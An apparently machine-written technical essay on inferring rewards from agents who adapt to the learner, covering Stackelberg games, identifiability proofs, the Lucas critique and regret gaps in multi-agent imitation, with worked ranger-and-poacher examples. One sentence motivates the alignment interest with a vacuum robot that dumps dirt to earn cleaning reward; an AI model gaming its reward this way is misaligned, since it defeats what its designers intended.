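# Reward learning from agents who adapt to the learner

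## Learning an objective from behaviour, and what changes after deployment

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. The methods assume that the agent acts more or less in its own interest, and search for an objective that would make sense of its recorded behaviour. A person or machine can then use that objective to predict the agent, do its job, or plan around it. This becomes difficult when the plan affects the agent, because the agent may then stop behaving as it did in the record.

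Rangers guarding a wildlife reserve might use years of records on where poachers strike to infer how much the poachers value each part of the reserve. If the rangers then move their patrols to the places the poachers seem to want most, the poachers may notice and go elsewhere. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, use this application to motivate their work and to test it in simulation. They point out that even a small error about the poachers' aims can produce a very poor patrol.

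A *reward* is a function that scores outcomes or actions, and modellers treat an agent as trying to get a high total reward. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, for what an agent does in each situation, such as "patrol the river six days in ten". The poachers are the *observed agents* and the ranger service is the *learner*. A *best response* is the policy that gives an agent the highest total reward, given what the others do. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the *leader* (here the rangers), commits to a policy first, and the other, the *follower* (the poachers), responds to it.

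Two notions of stability recur in this literature. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A traffic light does roughly this for two drivers at a crossing. Both definitions assume that when one player deviates, the others do not change their behaviour. But a leader needs to know how well a new policy will do once the follower has responded to it. Bergerault and colleagues call measures that ignore this response "oblivious". They judge a leader by its *Stackelberg sub-optimality*, which is how much it loses against a responding follower by using its chosen policy instead of the best one.

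### A small worked case

Poachers do not calculate perfectly, so modellers usually assume a *boundedly rational response*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. The standard formula is the softmax:

P(b) = exp(η × r̄(b)) / Σ exp(η × r̄(b′))

Here r̄(b) is the average reward of action b, given how often the leader takes each of its own actions, and the sum runs over every action b′ available to the follower. The inverse temperature η sets how sharply the follower responds to reward. At η = 0 the follower picks at random, and as η grows it approaches a pure best response. A follower that maximises its average reward plus 1/η times the entropy of its policy follows the same formula. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads over the actions.

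Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reserve consists of a river and a ridge. An unguarded raid is worth 3 to a poacher at the river and 2 at the ridge, and a raid that meets a patrol is worth nothing. The rangers can cover one place a day and count the poachers' take as their own loss. The value of η is 1. If the rangers split their patrols evenly, a raid's average reward is 1.5 at the river and 1.0 at the ridge, so the chance of a raid at the river is exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(1.0)), or about 62%.

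Now the rangers want a better patrol. If they have only recorded the poachers' policy, they will treat the 62–38 split as fixed. The best plan against a fixed split is to send every patrol to the river, which lowers the forecast loss from 1.31 to 0.76 per raid. The formula predicts a quite different result.

| Patrols at the river | Average reward, river | Average reward, ridge | Raids at the river | Loss per raid |
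|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 62% | 1.31 |
| 64% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 45% | 1.19 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 12% | 1.76 |

The plan that looked best makes things worse than before. A learner that knew the reward could run the formula for any patrol it liked, and it would settle on about 64% at the river. Sending everyone to the river has a Stackelberg sub-optimality of 0.57, the gap between the last two rows. (With two perfectly rational sides, the Nash equilibrium would put patrols at the river 60% of the time and raids there 40%.)

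The learner gets its estimate by inverting the formula. The logarithm of 62/38 is about 0.5, which is η times the difference between the two average rewards, so if the rangers know η, they can recover the difference. They cannot recover the averages themselves, because adding the same amount to both leaves the poachers' behaviour unchanged. The *feasible reward set* contains all rewards under which the observed behaviour would have been optimal. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this set is so large that no amount of data from one fixed patrol is enough to choose a good new one.

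### Why learn a reward at all

Copying an expert's actions is simpler than inferring a reward, and may be enough if nothing changes. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) proposed inferring rewards both to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the paper's reason for learning the reward rather than the policy, which is that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A driver's policy is tied to a particular car and road, while the driver's preferences about speed, comfort and safety should carry over to another car. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) also uses driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down by hand, since few people could state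 exactly how they trade off these preferences.

That second difficulty drew in alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Hand-written objectives can reward behaviour nobody intended. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning will do best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. If a machine could infer the objective from human behaviour, people wouldn't have to specify it correctly by hand.

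Mathematicians can partly settle whether rewards transfer, and the results are less encouraging than the original hope. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines the standard models of behaviour and finds that transfer is trivially safe when only the starting state changes. It finds no general guarantee when the environment's dynamics (the way actions lead to outcomes) or the weight on future rewards changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the guarantee fails even if the old and new dynamics are nearly the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two outcomes equally often, behaviour reflects only their average worth. If the odds change, the worth of each outcome matters, and the old data don't show it.

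More varied data help. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study learning from several experts who act in different environments. They call a reward ε-transferable if a policy that optimises it is within ε of optimal under the experts' true reward, in every environment of a given set. They regard perfect transfer (ε = 0) as unrealistic with finite data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to see demonstrations in. Their method first cycles through all the environments to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then picks environments to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, it needs significantly fewer demonstrations.

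This applies to the rangers because the patrol schedule is part of the poachers' environment. Changing the schedule puts the poachers in a new environment, and the rangers' estimate has to transfer to it.

### Three kinds of adaptation

"The poachers changed their behaviour" can describe quite different events, and the remedies differ too.

In the worked example, the poachers valued the river at 3 and the ridge at 2 throughout, and their raids shifted because the patrols did. When agents pursue the same aims in a new situation, a good enough estimate of their reward will predict how their behaviour will change. The learner's task is then to collect data that identify the reward precisely enough.

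The problem is worse if the poachers know that the rangers study the records. They might spend a season raiding the ridge, at some loss to themselves, so that the patrols move there and leave the river open. A *strategic demonstration* is behaviour chosen partly for what the learner will infer from it. It can also be meant to help, as when someone showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher exaggerates each movement to make it clearer. In either case, a learner that assumes the demonstrator is just pursuing the task will misinterpret the behaviour, and more data of the same sort will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

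People's aims can also change. A music service infers a listener's taste and plays more of what fits it, and after a year the listener loves a genre they used to be indifferent to. The service's estimate of the old taste may have been entirely correct, but it is now out of date, partly because of the service's own recommendations. Unlike the other cases, this one raises the question of whether the service should serve the old taste or the new one.

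Poachers might raid the ridge more often to avoid patrols, to mislead the rangers, or because they have found a buyer for an animal that lives only there. Raid counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, but deliberately varying the patrols or finding out what the poachers know about the rangers' methods could help.

### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered a version of this problem long before anyone applied inverse reinforcement learning to games. The large forecasting models of the 1960s and 1970s described an economy by equations whose coefficients were estimated from past data. Economists used these equations to predict the effects of a new tax or monetary policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) objected that the coefficients summarise decisions that households and firms make based on the policies they expect, so a change of policy changes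 the coefficients. In his notation, the models held the parameter vector θ fixed when it should have been θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the policymaker follows.

Lucas's example of the investment tax credit shows how large the error might be. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how taxes affect firms' demand for equipment, treating each tax change as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight recessions wants it to be temporary, so that firms buy equipment sooner to get it. Lucas compared the two cases, assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%. Introducing a frequent, short-lived credit raised firms' desired stock of capital about seven times as much as introducing a permanent one. For a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures come from a deliberately simple model in which firms adjust fully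 within a year, and Lucas expected the second figure to shrink somewhat under more realistic lags.

Lucas thought the forecasting models had a good short-term record that was likely to improve, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the coefficients as errors came in. But he argued that this success provided no evidence about what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, a learned model of poachers may predict their raids well for years under one patrol strategy and still be useless for choosing the next one.

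Lucas wrote that his argument was largely implicit in Friedman, Muth and Knight, and that the founders of econometrics, including Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Marschak's 1953 paper also gave practical advice, which Heckman (2010) calls Marschak's Maxim in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*. To answer a particular policy question, an economist often needs only the combinations of parameters that the policy leaves unchanged, rather than every parameter of a full model of behaviour. These combinations are often much easier to estimate.

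The proposed remedy is to estimate whatever stays the same when policy changes and recompute the rest. Heckman traces the clearest statement of this idea to Hurwicz in 1962, who called a relationship "structural" if it was invariant to a class of policy interventions, not necessarily to all of them. In one of Lucas's own examples, a model of inflation and output, producers respond to surprise price rises because they cannot tell whether their own product has risen in price or all prices have gone up. The strength of the response is two numbers multiplied together. One reflects how readily producers shift work from one period to another, and Lucas expected it to be reasonably stable. The other depends on how volatile the general price level is, so it changes with government policy.

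An agent's reward appears to stay the same when the learner's policy changes. In the reserve, the 62–38 split is specific to one patrol schedule, but the poachers' values of 3 and 2 would still hold if the rangers changed that schedule. In a parallel to Marschak's economy of effort, Bergerault and colleagues require only *strategic identifiability* rather than exact recovery of the reward. This means that the data determine the reward well enough for the learner to choose a near-optimal policy against agents who respond.

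Structural estimation has a mixed record in economics. Heckman lists early structural estimates that varied widely with the assumptions behind them, some of them "absurd", and a well-known 1986 study by LaLonde that many economists took to show that such methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. He also cites his 1989 reply with Hotz, which found that the models closely matched the experiment once the researchers had discarded those that failed to fit the data from before the programme. That is a fair defence, but several different rewards may fit the earlier data. The method also assumes that the agents' rewards are invariant, which is reasonable when they pursue the same aims in a new situation but false by definition when their aims have changed.

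A further problem arises even if aims are stable, because the usual structural method assumes that agents gave a policy change no chance of happening. Chemla and Hennessy's *Equilibrium Counterfactuals* puts the modeller inside the economy, where firms understand that policy may change and that modellers' estimates guide the change. The firms' past behaviour then already reflects the change they thought might come. Estimates that ignore this can be too low, too high or of the wrong sign, and the paper illustrates the bias with a calibration to the 2017 tax cut. To remove the bias, the modeller repeatedly revises the expectations of the agents in the model until they match the policy advice the model produces. For the rangers, that would mean modelling what the poachers believed about future patrols at the time of the recorded behaviour.

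## Proofs that observed play can fit rewards that predict different responses

Even if the poachers' aims never change and nobody expects new patrols, the record of their raids may be a poor guide for the rangers, because several rewards can fit it perfectly and predict quite different reactions to a new patrol. Most proofs of this use games small enough to check by hand.

### What the learner has to get right

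Let μ stand for the leader's policy, and J(μ) for the average reward it earns the leader once the follower has responded. The Stackelberg sub-optimality of μ is

SubOpt(μ) = max J(μ′) − J(μ)

where μ′ ranges over all the policies the leader could choose. A learner picks one reward from the feasible reward set as its estimate and adopts the policy that is best against it. Strategic identifiability, the standard that Bergerault and colleagues set, requires the data to guarantee that this policy has a low SubOpt under the true reward.

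The feasible set depends on the policy the leader was using, because the other players are part of the environment in which the learner infers a reward. If you fix every other player's policy and average over their actions, a game becomes a single-agent problem with its own rewards and transition probabilities. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021) use this reduction in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to infer each player's reward separately. They prove that the observed equilibrium is still an equilibrium under the inferred rewards, to within the error of the single-agent method.

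This saves a lot of computation, but each inferred reward depends only on the player's own action, because the method averages out the other players' actions. In a payoff table with one row for each action of the opponent, the method recovers a single row or a weighted mix of rows. The learner needs the rest of the table to predict what happens when the opponent changes its policy.

### A game in which more data does not help

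The impossibility proof of Bergerault and colleagues uses an abstract game in which each side has two actions. In a version set in the reserve, the rangers patrol either the river or the ridge each day, and a visitor goes to one of the two. Rhinos live on the ridge, so the rangers score 1 when the visitor goes to the river and 0 otherwise. The rangers have always split their patrols evenly. They don't know whether the visitors are hikers, who feel safer near a patrol, or poachers, who avoid one.

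| Patrol | Hiker at river | Hiker at ridge | Poacher at river | Poacher at ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With an even split, either place is worth 0.5 on average to either kind of visitor, so both kinds choose at random. If the rangers then move every patrol to the river and η is 2, a hiker goes to the river with probability exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)), or 0.731. For a poacher the exponents are swapped, so the probability is 0.269.

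| Patrols at the river | Hikers at the river | Poachers at the river | SubOpt if hikers | SubOpt if poachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 100% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0.462 |

The rangers should guard the river if the visitors are hikers and the ridge if they are poachers. Whatever patrol they choose, their losses in the two cases add up to 0.462, so the loss in at least one case is 0.231 or more.

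Keeping records for longer doesn't help. As long as the patrols are evenly split, each visit is a fair coin toss under both rewards, so a longer record only shows more precisely that visitors go to the river half the time. Any method of choosing patrols from the records will therefore recommend each patrol with the same probability for hikers as for poachers. No patrol has a small loss in both cases, so the method's chances of success with hikers and with poachers add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 50% or lower.

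The argument does not depend on the even split. For any reference policy, Bergerault and colleagues construct two opposite rewards whose differences cancel under that policy. At η = 2, the two losses add up to at least 0.381. Their Lemma 2 states a weaker bound than this sum allows, which is that no algorithm limited to that one policy can guarantee a loss of 0.127 or less with probability above one half.

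If the rangers instead patrolled the river for eleven days and judged by where most of the visitors turned up, they would identify the visitors correctly about 95% of the time.

### Counting equations

Whether one policy is enough comes down to linear algebra, if the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights ω. Let ψ(b) be the average features of the follower's action b under the leader's policy. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives one equation for each action b other than a baseline action b₁:

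(ψ(b) − ψ(b₁)) · ω = (1/η) × log(P(b) / P(b₁))

A follower with |B| actions thus provides |B| − 1 equations. Stacking the differences on the left gives a matrix Φ with d columns. The equations determine ω uniquely if and only if Φ has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. This is impossible when |B| − 1 is smaller than d. If every cell of the payoff table has its own unknown value, d is the number of cells, so a single policy can never determine ω.

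The same problem arises in a less contrived case with the poachers from the first worked example, who valued the river at 3 and the ridge at 2. Suppose the rangers know that a raid that meets a patrol is worth nothing and that η is 1, but don't know the two values. Raids under the even patrol reveal only that the river is worth 1 more than the ridge, so values of 10 and 9 fit the record just as well as 3 and 2. But if the rangers put 64% of their patrols at the river, values of 10 and 9 predict that 10% of raids will be there, while 3 and 2 predict 45%. If the true values were 10 and 9, the rangers would lose 5.54 per raid with this patrol, compared with 4.74 with the best patrol (about 53% at the river).

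A second patrol schedule adds a second equation. If the rangers try the 64% patrol and see 45% of raids at the river, the equations are

0.50 × river − 0.50 × ridge = 0.5

0.36 × river − 0.64 × ridge = −0.2

and the only solution is 3 and 2.

Some features of the follower's rewards can't be learned whatever the leader tries. If someone paid the poachers a bonus of 5 every day the rangers patrolled the river, wherever the poachers went, their behaviour would stay the same under every patrol. A learner that knows none of the follower's rewards in advance can't detect a constant added to all of them for one leader action. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that such shifts don't affect the leader's best policy either, so the learner can ignore them. The hiker and the poacher differ by more than a constant shift. Their gains from choosing the river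 over the ridge are opposites, and each averages to zero under a 50–50 patrol. The learner has to resolve differences like this, which cancel only under the policy it has observed.

### Mistaking one kind of game for another

A learner that observes both sides of a game may still be unable to tell whether they are partners or rivals. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose an observer sees both hunt stag, as they do in one of the game's equilibria. This implies that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. It does not constrain the other payoffs, so all the games below fit the observation.

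| Payoffs (hunter 1, hunter 2) | Both hunt stag | Only hunter 1 hunts stag | Only hunter 2 hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true stag hunt | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First alternative | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Second alternative | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium, and each hunter worries that the other will hunt hare. In the first alternative, hunting stag is better whatever the other does, so this worry disappears. The second alternative has new equilibria in which one hunter takes a loss hunting stag while the other gains from hunting hare. Bergerault and colleagues conclude more generally that it may be impossible to tell from feasible reward sets whether a game is collaborative or competitive.

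Useless rewards also fit the data in single-agent problems. For example, a constant reward makes every policy optimal. But Freihaut and Ramponi point out that all optimal policies in a single-agent problem have the same value, whereas different equilibria of a game can give the players very different values. They consider admitting only rewards that account for every equilibrium of the original game. This would remove the strange alternatives, but computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general, and an observer usually sees only one.

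Fu and colleagues ran into the same problem with a working algorithm. They gave it one equilibrium of the game Chicken, in which two drivers approach an intersection and each can swerve or go straight. If one goes straight while the other swerves, the first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If they crash, each loses 10. In the demonstrated equilibrium, driver 1 swerved and driver 2 went straight. The inferred rewards reproduced this play perfectly, but they removed the conflict between the drivers, because under them driver 1 prefers swerving whatever driver 2 does and driver 2 always prefers going straight. If driver 2 began to swerve, these rewards would predict that driver 1 keeps swerving, but the real driver 1 would go straight.

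Fu and colleagues propose measuring what such a reward lacks with a test of "game understanding", which they call player-agnostic rationality. For each player, the test compares the most it could earn against a given set of opponents under the learned reward with the most it could earn against them under the true reward. The learned reward passes only if these two amounts differ by less than ε for every possible set of opponents, so a reward that fits one equilibrium perfectly may still fail.

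The idea is good, but the definition compares only how much players could earn, ignoring what they would do to earn it. A hiker and a poacher who play perfectly earn the same amount against every possible patrol. For example, if all the patrols are at the river, the hiker earns 0.75 there and the poacher earns 0.75 at the ridge. A hiker's reward therefore passes the test as a perfect model of a poacher. Adding 5 to every reward fails the test, even though it changes nobody's behaviour. Stackelberg sub-optimality has neither problem because it depends on the follower's actual response.

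### Why mistakes are informative

If a perfectly rational follower chooses the river, the rangers learn that the river is at least as good as the ridge, but not how much better it is. They learn more from a follower that sometimes makes mistakes, because it makes a mistake less often when that mistake loses more reward. Wu and colleagues call this the "blessing of bounded rationality".

The paper gives an example in which the extra information matters a lot. The follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. The leader's payoffs are as follows.

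| Leader's action | Follower picks the worse action | Follower picks the good action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.9 |
| Second | −99 | 1.1 |

A perfectly rational follower never picks the worse action, so the leader should always play its second action and collect 1.1. But Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people's η was about 7.6, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At that value, the follower picks the worse action about 32% of the time. The leader then loses about 31 on average with its second action, and would gain about 32 with its first. A leader that assumed perfect rationality would have no reason to find out how much the follower's payoffs from the two actions differ.

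Freihaut and Ramponi use noise to rescue the stag hunt. When both players respond noisily, and each responds to the other's noisy play, the outcome is a *quantal response equilibrium*. Suppose that both hunters have the payoffs of the true game above, with η = 0.5 for hunter 1 and η = 1 for hunter 2. Hunter 1 then hunts stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89% of the time. Let x be what a hunter gains by choosing stag when the other hunts stag, and y what it gains by choosing hare when the other hunts hare. Inverting the softmax for each hunter gives

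0.89x − 0.11y ≈ 2.5

0.78x − 0.22y ≈ 2.1

The solution is close to x = 3 and y = 1, as in the true game, and it rules out both alternatives.

The two equations differ because the hunters have different partners. Hunter 1's partner hunts stag 89% of the time, and hunter 2's partner 78%. In effect, the observer sees the same payoffs in two environments, much as the rangers do when they try a second patrol. This works only because the observer knows that the hunters share a payoff table and how noisy each one is. Freihaut and Ramponi show that without such knowledge, noisy play reveals only what each action is worth on average against the other player's current policy, and that even assuming a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, leaves too few equations.

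They do find one case in which the reward is identifiable up to a constant. The game must be zero-sum, and the reward must be a sum of two parts, each depending on only one player's action. But in a one-shot game with such a reward, a player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, so the assumption avoids the ambiguity by removing the interaction that made the problem hard. In longer games, the players can still affect each other through the situations their actions lead to.

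The leader therefore has to vary its policy even when the follower's responses are noisy. The hikers and poachers responded noisily, and their records were still identical. Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can recover everything that matters about the follower's reward from its exact response probabilities to m linearly independent policies, however many actions the follower has. (Linear independence means that no policy in the set is a weighted combination of the others.) Their simplest method plays each of the leader's actions on its own for a while. In the reserve, every patrol would spend a period at the river, then a period at the ridge. Each period leaves the other place open to poachers, so the leader gives up some protection to get this information.

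In practice the leader sees individual choices rather than probabilities. The number of observations it needs then grows roughly as m / (ρε²), where ε is the accuracy it wants and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action. This is far better than the worst case for a perfectly rational follower, where earlier work found that the number can grow exponentially with the size of the game. But ρ falls quickly as the follower becomes more careful. If one action is worse than the best by 0.5, a follower with η = 8 picks it once for every 55 times it picks the best action. At η = 16, the ratio is one to about 3,000. Wu and colleagues propose a variant that perturbs the leader's policy whenever the follower seems to be settling on a single action. The variant helps at first, but its performance degrades as η rises further. They tested on randomly generated games because they couldn't get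 the security data they wanted, and some tests used ten million observations per game, far more than rangers would have.

The method also assumes that the softmax correctly describes the follower's mistakes. If poachers return to the river out of habit, a learner will mistake the habit for a preference. Wu and colleagues expect their message to hold for many other models of bounded rationality, but they prove it only for the softmax. An error in η is less serious. The follower's behaviour depends only on η multiplied by the reward, so a learner that assumes half the true η will infer rewards twice as large and still predict the same responses. Those predictions will be wrong if η later changes, for example because higher penalties make the poachers more careful.

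### How exact the reward has to be

One reply to these results, already implicit in strategic identifiability, is that nobody needs the exact reward. Wu and colleagues call exact recovery "unnecessary and almost unrealistic". The reply is clearly right about constant shifts. In the two-action game, no set of patrols can reveal all four unknown follower rewards, but two distinct patrols reveal the two differences that determine the visitors' behaviour, which are all the rangers need. The reply also applies when every feasible reward leads to roughly the same policy, or when the remaining uncertainty concerns responses that the leader doesn't care about.

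It doesn't help with Lemma 2, where one feasible reward predicts that guarding the river will attract visitors and the other predicts that it will drive them away. The rangers can't improve on their present policy without knowing which prediction is correct.

Between these extremes, a leader can tolerate some error in its estimate of the follower's reward. Even a tiny error can matter when the follower is perfectly rational, because the leader's best policy often leaves the follower almost indifferent between two actions, and a slight misjudgement by the leader will make the follower choose the wrong one. Wu and colleagues prove that the leader can limit its loss if the game has a large enough *inducibility gap*, σ. This is the largest margin such that, for every follower action, some leader policy makes that action the follower's best by at least σ. The leader first works out its best policy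 under the estimated reward and the response it hopes to get. It then mixes in a little of the policy that makes this response the best by the widest margin. If no entry in the estimate is off by more than ε (ignoring constant shifts) and the estimated game has a σ above 5ε, the leader's loss is at most 6ε / (σ − 2ε).

That guarantee is hard to use. To keep the loss within 0.03 when σ is 0.2, ε has to be about 0.001. The theorem's condition is on the average error over the payoff table, and all of that error might be in one cell, so for a ten-by-ten game the average has to be 100 times smaller, or 0.00001. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a leader may do well with a much rougher estimate. Errors in the estimate also matter less with a noisy follower than with a perfect one, because a noisy follower's behaviour changes gradually as the leader's policy changes.

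### From worst cases to ordinary ones

Lemma 2 proves that a harmful ambiguity can exist for any fixed policy. It doesn't establish how often one does, because the two rewards in the proof are chosen to fit the policy. Real rangers usually know that poachers avoid patrols, which rules out the hiker's reward before they look at any data. Their uncertainty is more like not knowing whether the values are 3 and 2 or 10 and 9, where a wrong guess lowers their payoff but doesn't reverse the advice. The guaranteed loss also depends on η. It shrinks towards zero for a follower that hardly responds to reward, and it never exceeds one sixth when the leader's payoff is scaled from 0 to 1.

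The proof also assumes that the leader's policy never varied. Few real records meet this assumption exactly, because staff fall ill and roads flood, but small variations carry little information. Suppose the rangers had sometimes sent 52% of their patrols to the river instead of 50%. Hikers would then have gone there 51% of the time and poachers 49%. The rangers would need about 6,800 days at the new setting to tell with 95% reliability which group they were facing, compared with eleven days if they sent every patrol to the river. A record with small variations can therefore be almost as useless as one with none, even though the theorem doesn't cover it. This is a reason for a learner to vary its policy on purpose, as the active method of Bergerault and colleagues does.

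Fu and colleagues provide some evidence that the problem arises even in settings that weren't constructed to produce it. They simulated first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. After inferring one bidder's reward from its play against three rivals, they made the rivals value the item less and let the bidding settle again. They compared two kinds of inferred reward, a neural network and a formula whose only unknown is what the item is worth to the bidder. They also compared these with having the bidder keep its old bidding rule.

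| Bidder 1's average payoff | Original rivals | Changed rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Formula with one unknown | 0.252 | 0.458 |
| Neural network reward | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Old bidding rule | 0.208 | 0.386 |

The formula stayed within 2% of the true reward. The network's shortfall grew from 13% to 21%, which Fu and colleagues attribute to a network being free to fit the original auction with a reward that has a different meaning outside it. The old bidding rule fell 19% short at first and 17% short afterwards, though its results varied widely between runs. So the experiment is better evidence for rewards with few unknowns than against copying behaviour. The formula also had an advantage that rangers would lack, because an auction's rules specify everything about the payoffs except what the item is worth to each bidder.

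## Proofs that copying a coordinated group does not make it stable

A learner can copy a group's behavior without deciding which of the possible rewards explains it. Copying works well enough if everyone keeps following the copied policy. But Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* that even a perfect copy can give someone a strong reason to deviate from it.

The running example is a route-guidance app. It acts as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium, privately recommending an action to each driver at each step of a journey. Its developers don't know what each driver wants, so they train a new version on the recommendations of an expert, such as the previous version. Some drivers do whatever the app recommends. Others ignore it when they think they can do better, as a busy driver might when sent on a long detour.

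### Value gap and regret gap

Let σ be the learned policy and σ_E the expert's, and let J_i(σ) be the total reward that driver i can expect over a journey of H steps if everyone obeys σ. The *value gap* is

ValueGap = max_i [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)]

This is how much the driver who loses most from the new policy loses, provided that everyone obeys.

A *deviation* φ is a rule by which one driver replaces the app's recommendations with its own choices, such as "take the first exit, whatever the app recommends". Write J_i(σ, φ) for what driver i earns by following φ while all the others obey. The *regret* R(σ) of a policy is the most that any driver could gain in this way, and the *regret gap* compares the learner's regret with the expert's:

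R(σ) = max_{i, φ} [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)]

RegretGap = R(σ) − R(σ_E)

A policy with zero regret produces a correlated equilibrium. If nobody can gain more than δ₁ by disobeying the expert, and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then nobody can gain more than δ₁ + δ₂ by disobeying the learner. A small regret gap therefore guarantees that the learner's recommendations are stable only if the expert's were. If drivers often had good reason to ignore the old app, they may have just as much reason to ignore a new one with a regret gap of zero.

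Tang and colleagues credit the idea of the regret gap to Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), whose *Computational Rationalization* covered only one-shot games. Fu and colleagues, who ran the auction experiment, briefly considered the regret gap for games with several steps but offered no algorithm for reducing it.

With a single agent, the two gaps are equal. The agent's regret is the best total it could achieve minus what its policy earns, and the best total cancels when you subtract one policy's regret from another's. So researchers who built imitation methods for single robots did not need to distinguish the two gaps.

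In a group, the regret gap can be zero when the value gap is not, and vice versa. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if both take route A, 2 if both take route B, and 0 if they take different routes. When both are on the same route, neither gains by switching alone, so an app that always recommends A to both has zero regret, and so does one that always recommends B. If the expert recommended B and the learner recommends A, the regret gap is zero but the value gap is 1.

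Tang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward and the agents can use every possible deviation. Their proof uses rewards that are −1 for one combination of state and actions and 0 for all others. A driver can always avoid the penalty by disobeying, so the regret measures how often the policy incurs it. If the learner and the expert have equal regrets under every such reward, each combination must occur equally often under both policies.

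### How a perfect copy fails

A learner can also match the expert's value exactly and still have a large regret gap. Suppose two drivers make a 30-stage journey, and the expert always sends both along the ring road, where each scores 0 per stage. If driver 1 turns off at the first stage, both drivers must choose between a main road and a side street at the second stage. Their choices determine what they score in each of the remaining 28 stages.

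| Score per stage (driver 1, driver 2) | Driver 2 on the main road | Driver 2 on the side street |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 on the main road | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Driver 1 on the side street | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |

A driver who takes the side street alone gets ahead and delays the other, but the street jams if both take it. If driver 1 had turned off the ring road, the expert would have sent it to the main road and driver 2 to the side street. Driver 1 would then have lost 28 whichever road it took, so it never turned off, and the records don't include the expert's advice for the junction. The learner copies the ring-road advice perfectly but has to guess what to advise at the junction, and it happens to recommend the main road to both drivers.

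If driver 1 now turns onto the side street, it gains 28. Tang and colleagues write such a gain, J₁(σ, φ) − J₁(σ), as the sum of three terms.

| Term | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| J₁(σ, φ) − J₁(σ_E, φ) | How much more the deviation earns under the learner than under the expert | 28 − (−28) = 56 |
| J₁(σ_E, φ) − J₁(σ_E) | What driver 1 would have gained by deviating under the expert | −28 − 0 = −28 |
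| J₁(σ_E) − J₁(σ) | What driver 1 loses under the learner if everyone obeys | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Good demonstrations make J₁(σ_E) − J₁(σ) small. The learner can't change J₁(σ_E, φ) − J₁(σ_E), which depends only on the expert. The demonstrations don't control J₁(σ, φ) − J₁(σ_E, φ), because it depends on advice in states that the group reaches only when someone disobeys.

Theorem 4.3 of Tang and colleagues proves the same result with two agents who have three actions each, a₁, a₂ and a₃. The expert and the learner both start by recommending a₁ to each agent, which leads through a chain of states with no reward. If agent 1 plays a₂ instead, the game moves to a state that agents never visit when they obey the expert. There the expert would recommend a₃ to both agents, and agent 1 could gain nothing by disobeying again. The learner recommends a₁ to both, so agent 1 can play a₂ a second time and reach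 a chain of H − 2 states that each give a reward of 1.

The expert's regret is therefore 0 and the learner's is H − 2, so the regret gap grows linearly with the length of the game. Yet the learner plays every action in every state exactly as often as the expert does, so its value gap is zero under any reward, and more demonstrations would only confirm the match.

In this construction both agents receive the same reward, so the deviation makes both better off. A regret gap measures the incentive to disobey, whether or not disobeying hurts anyone. In the road example, disobeying hurts driver 2, who loses the 28 that driver 1 gains.

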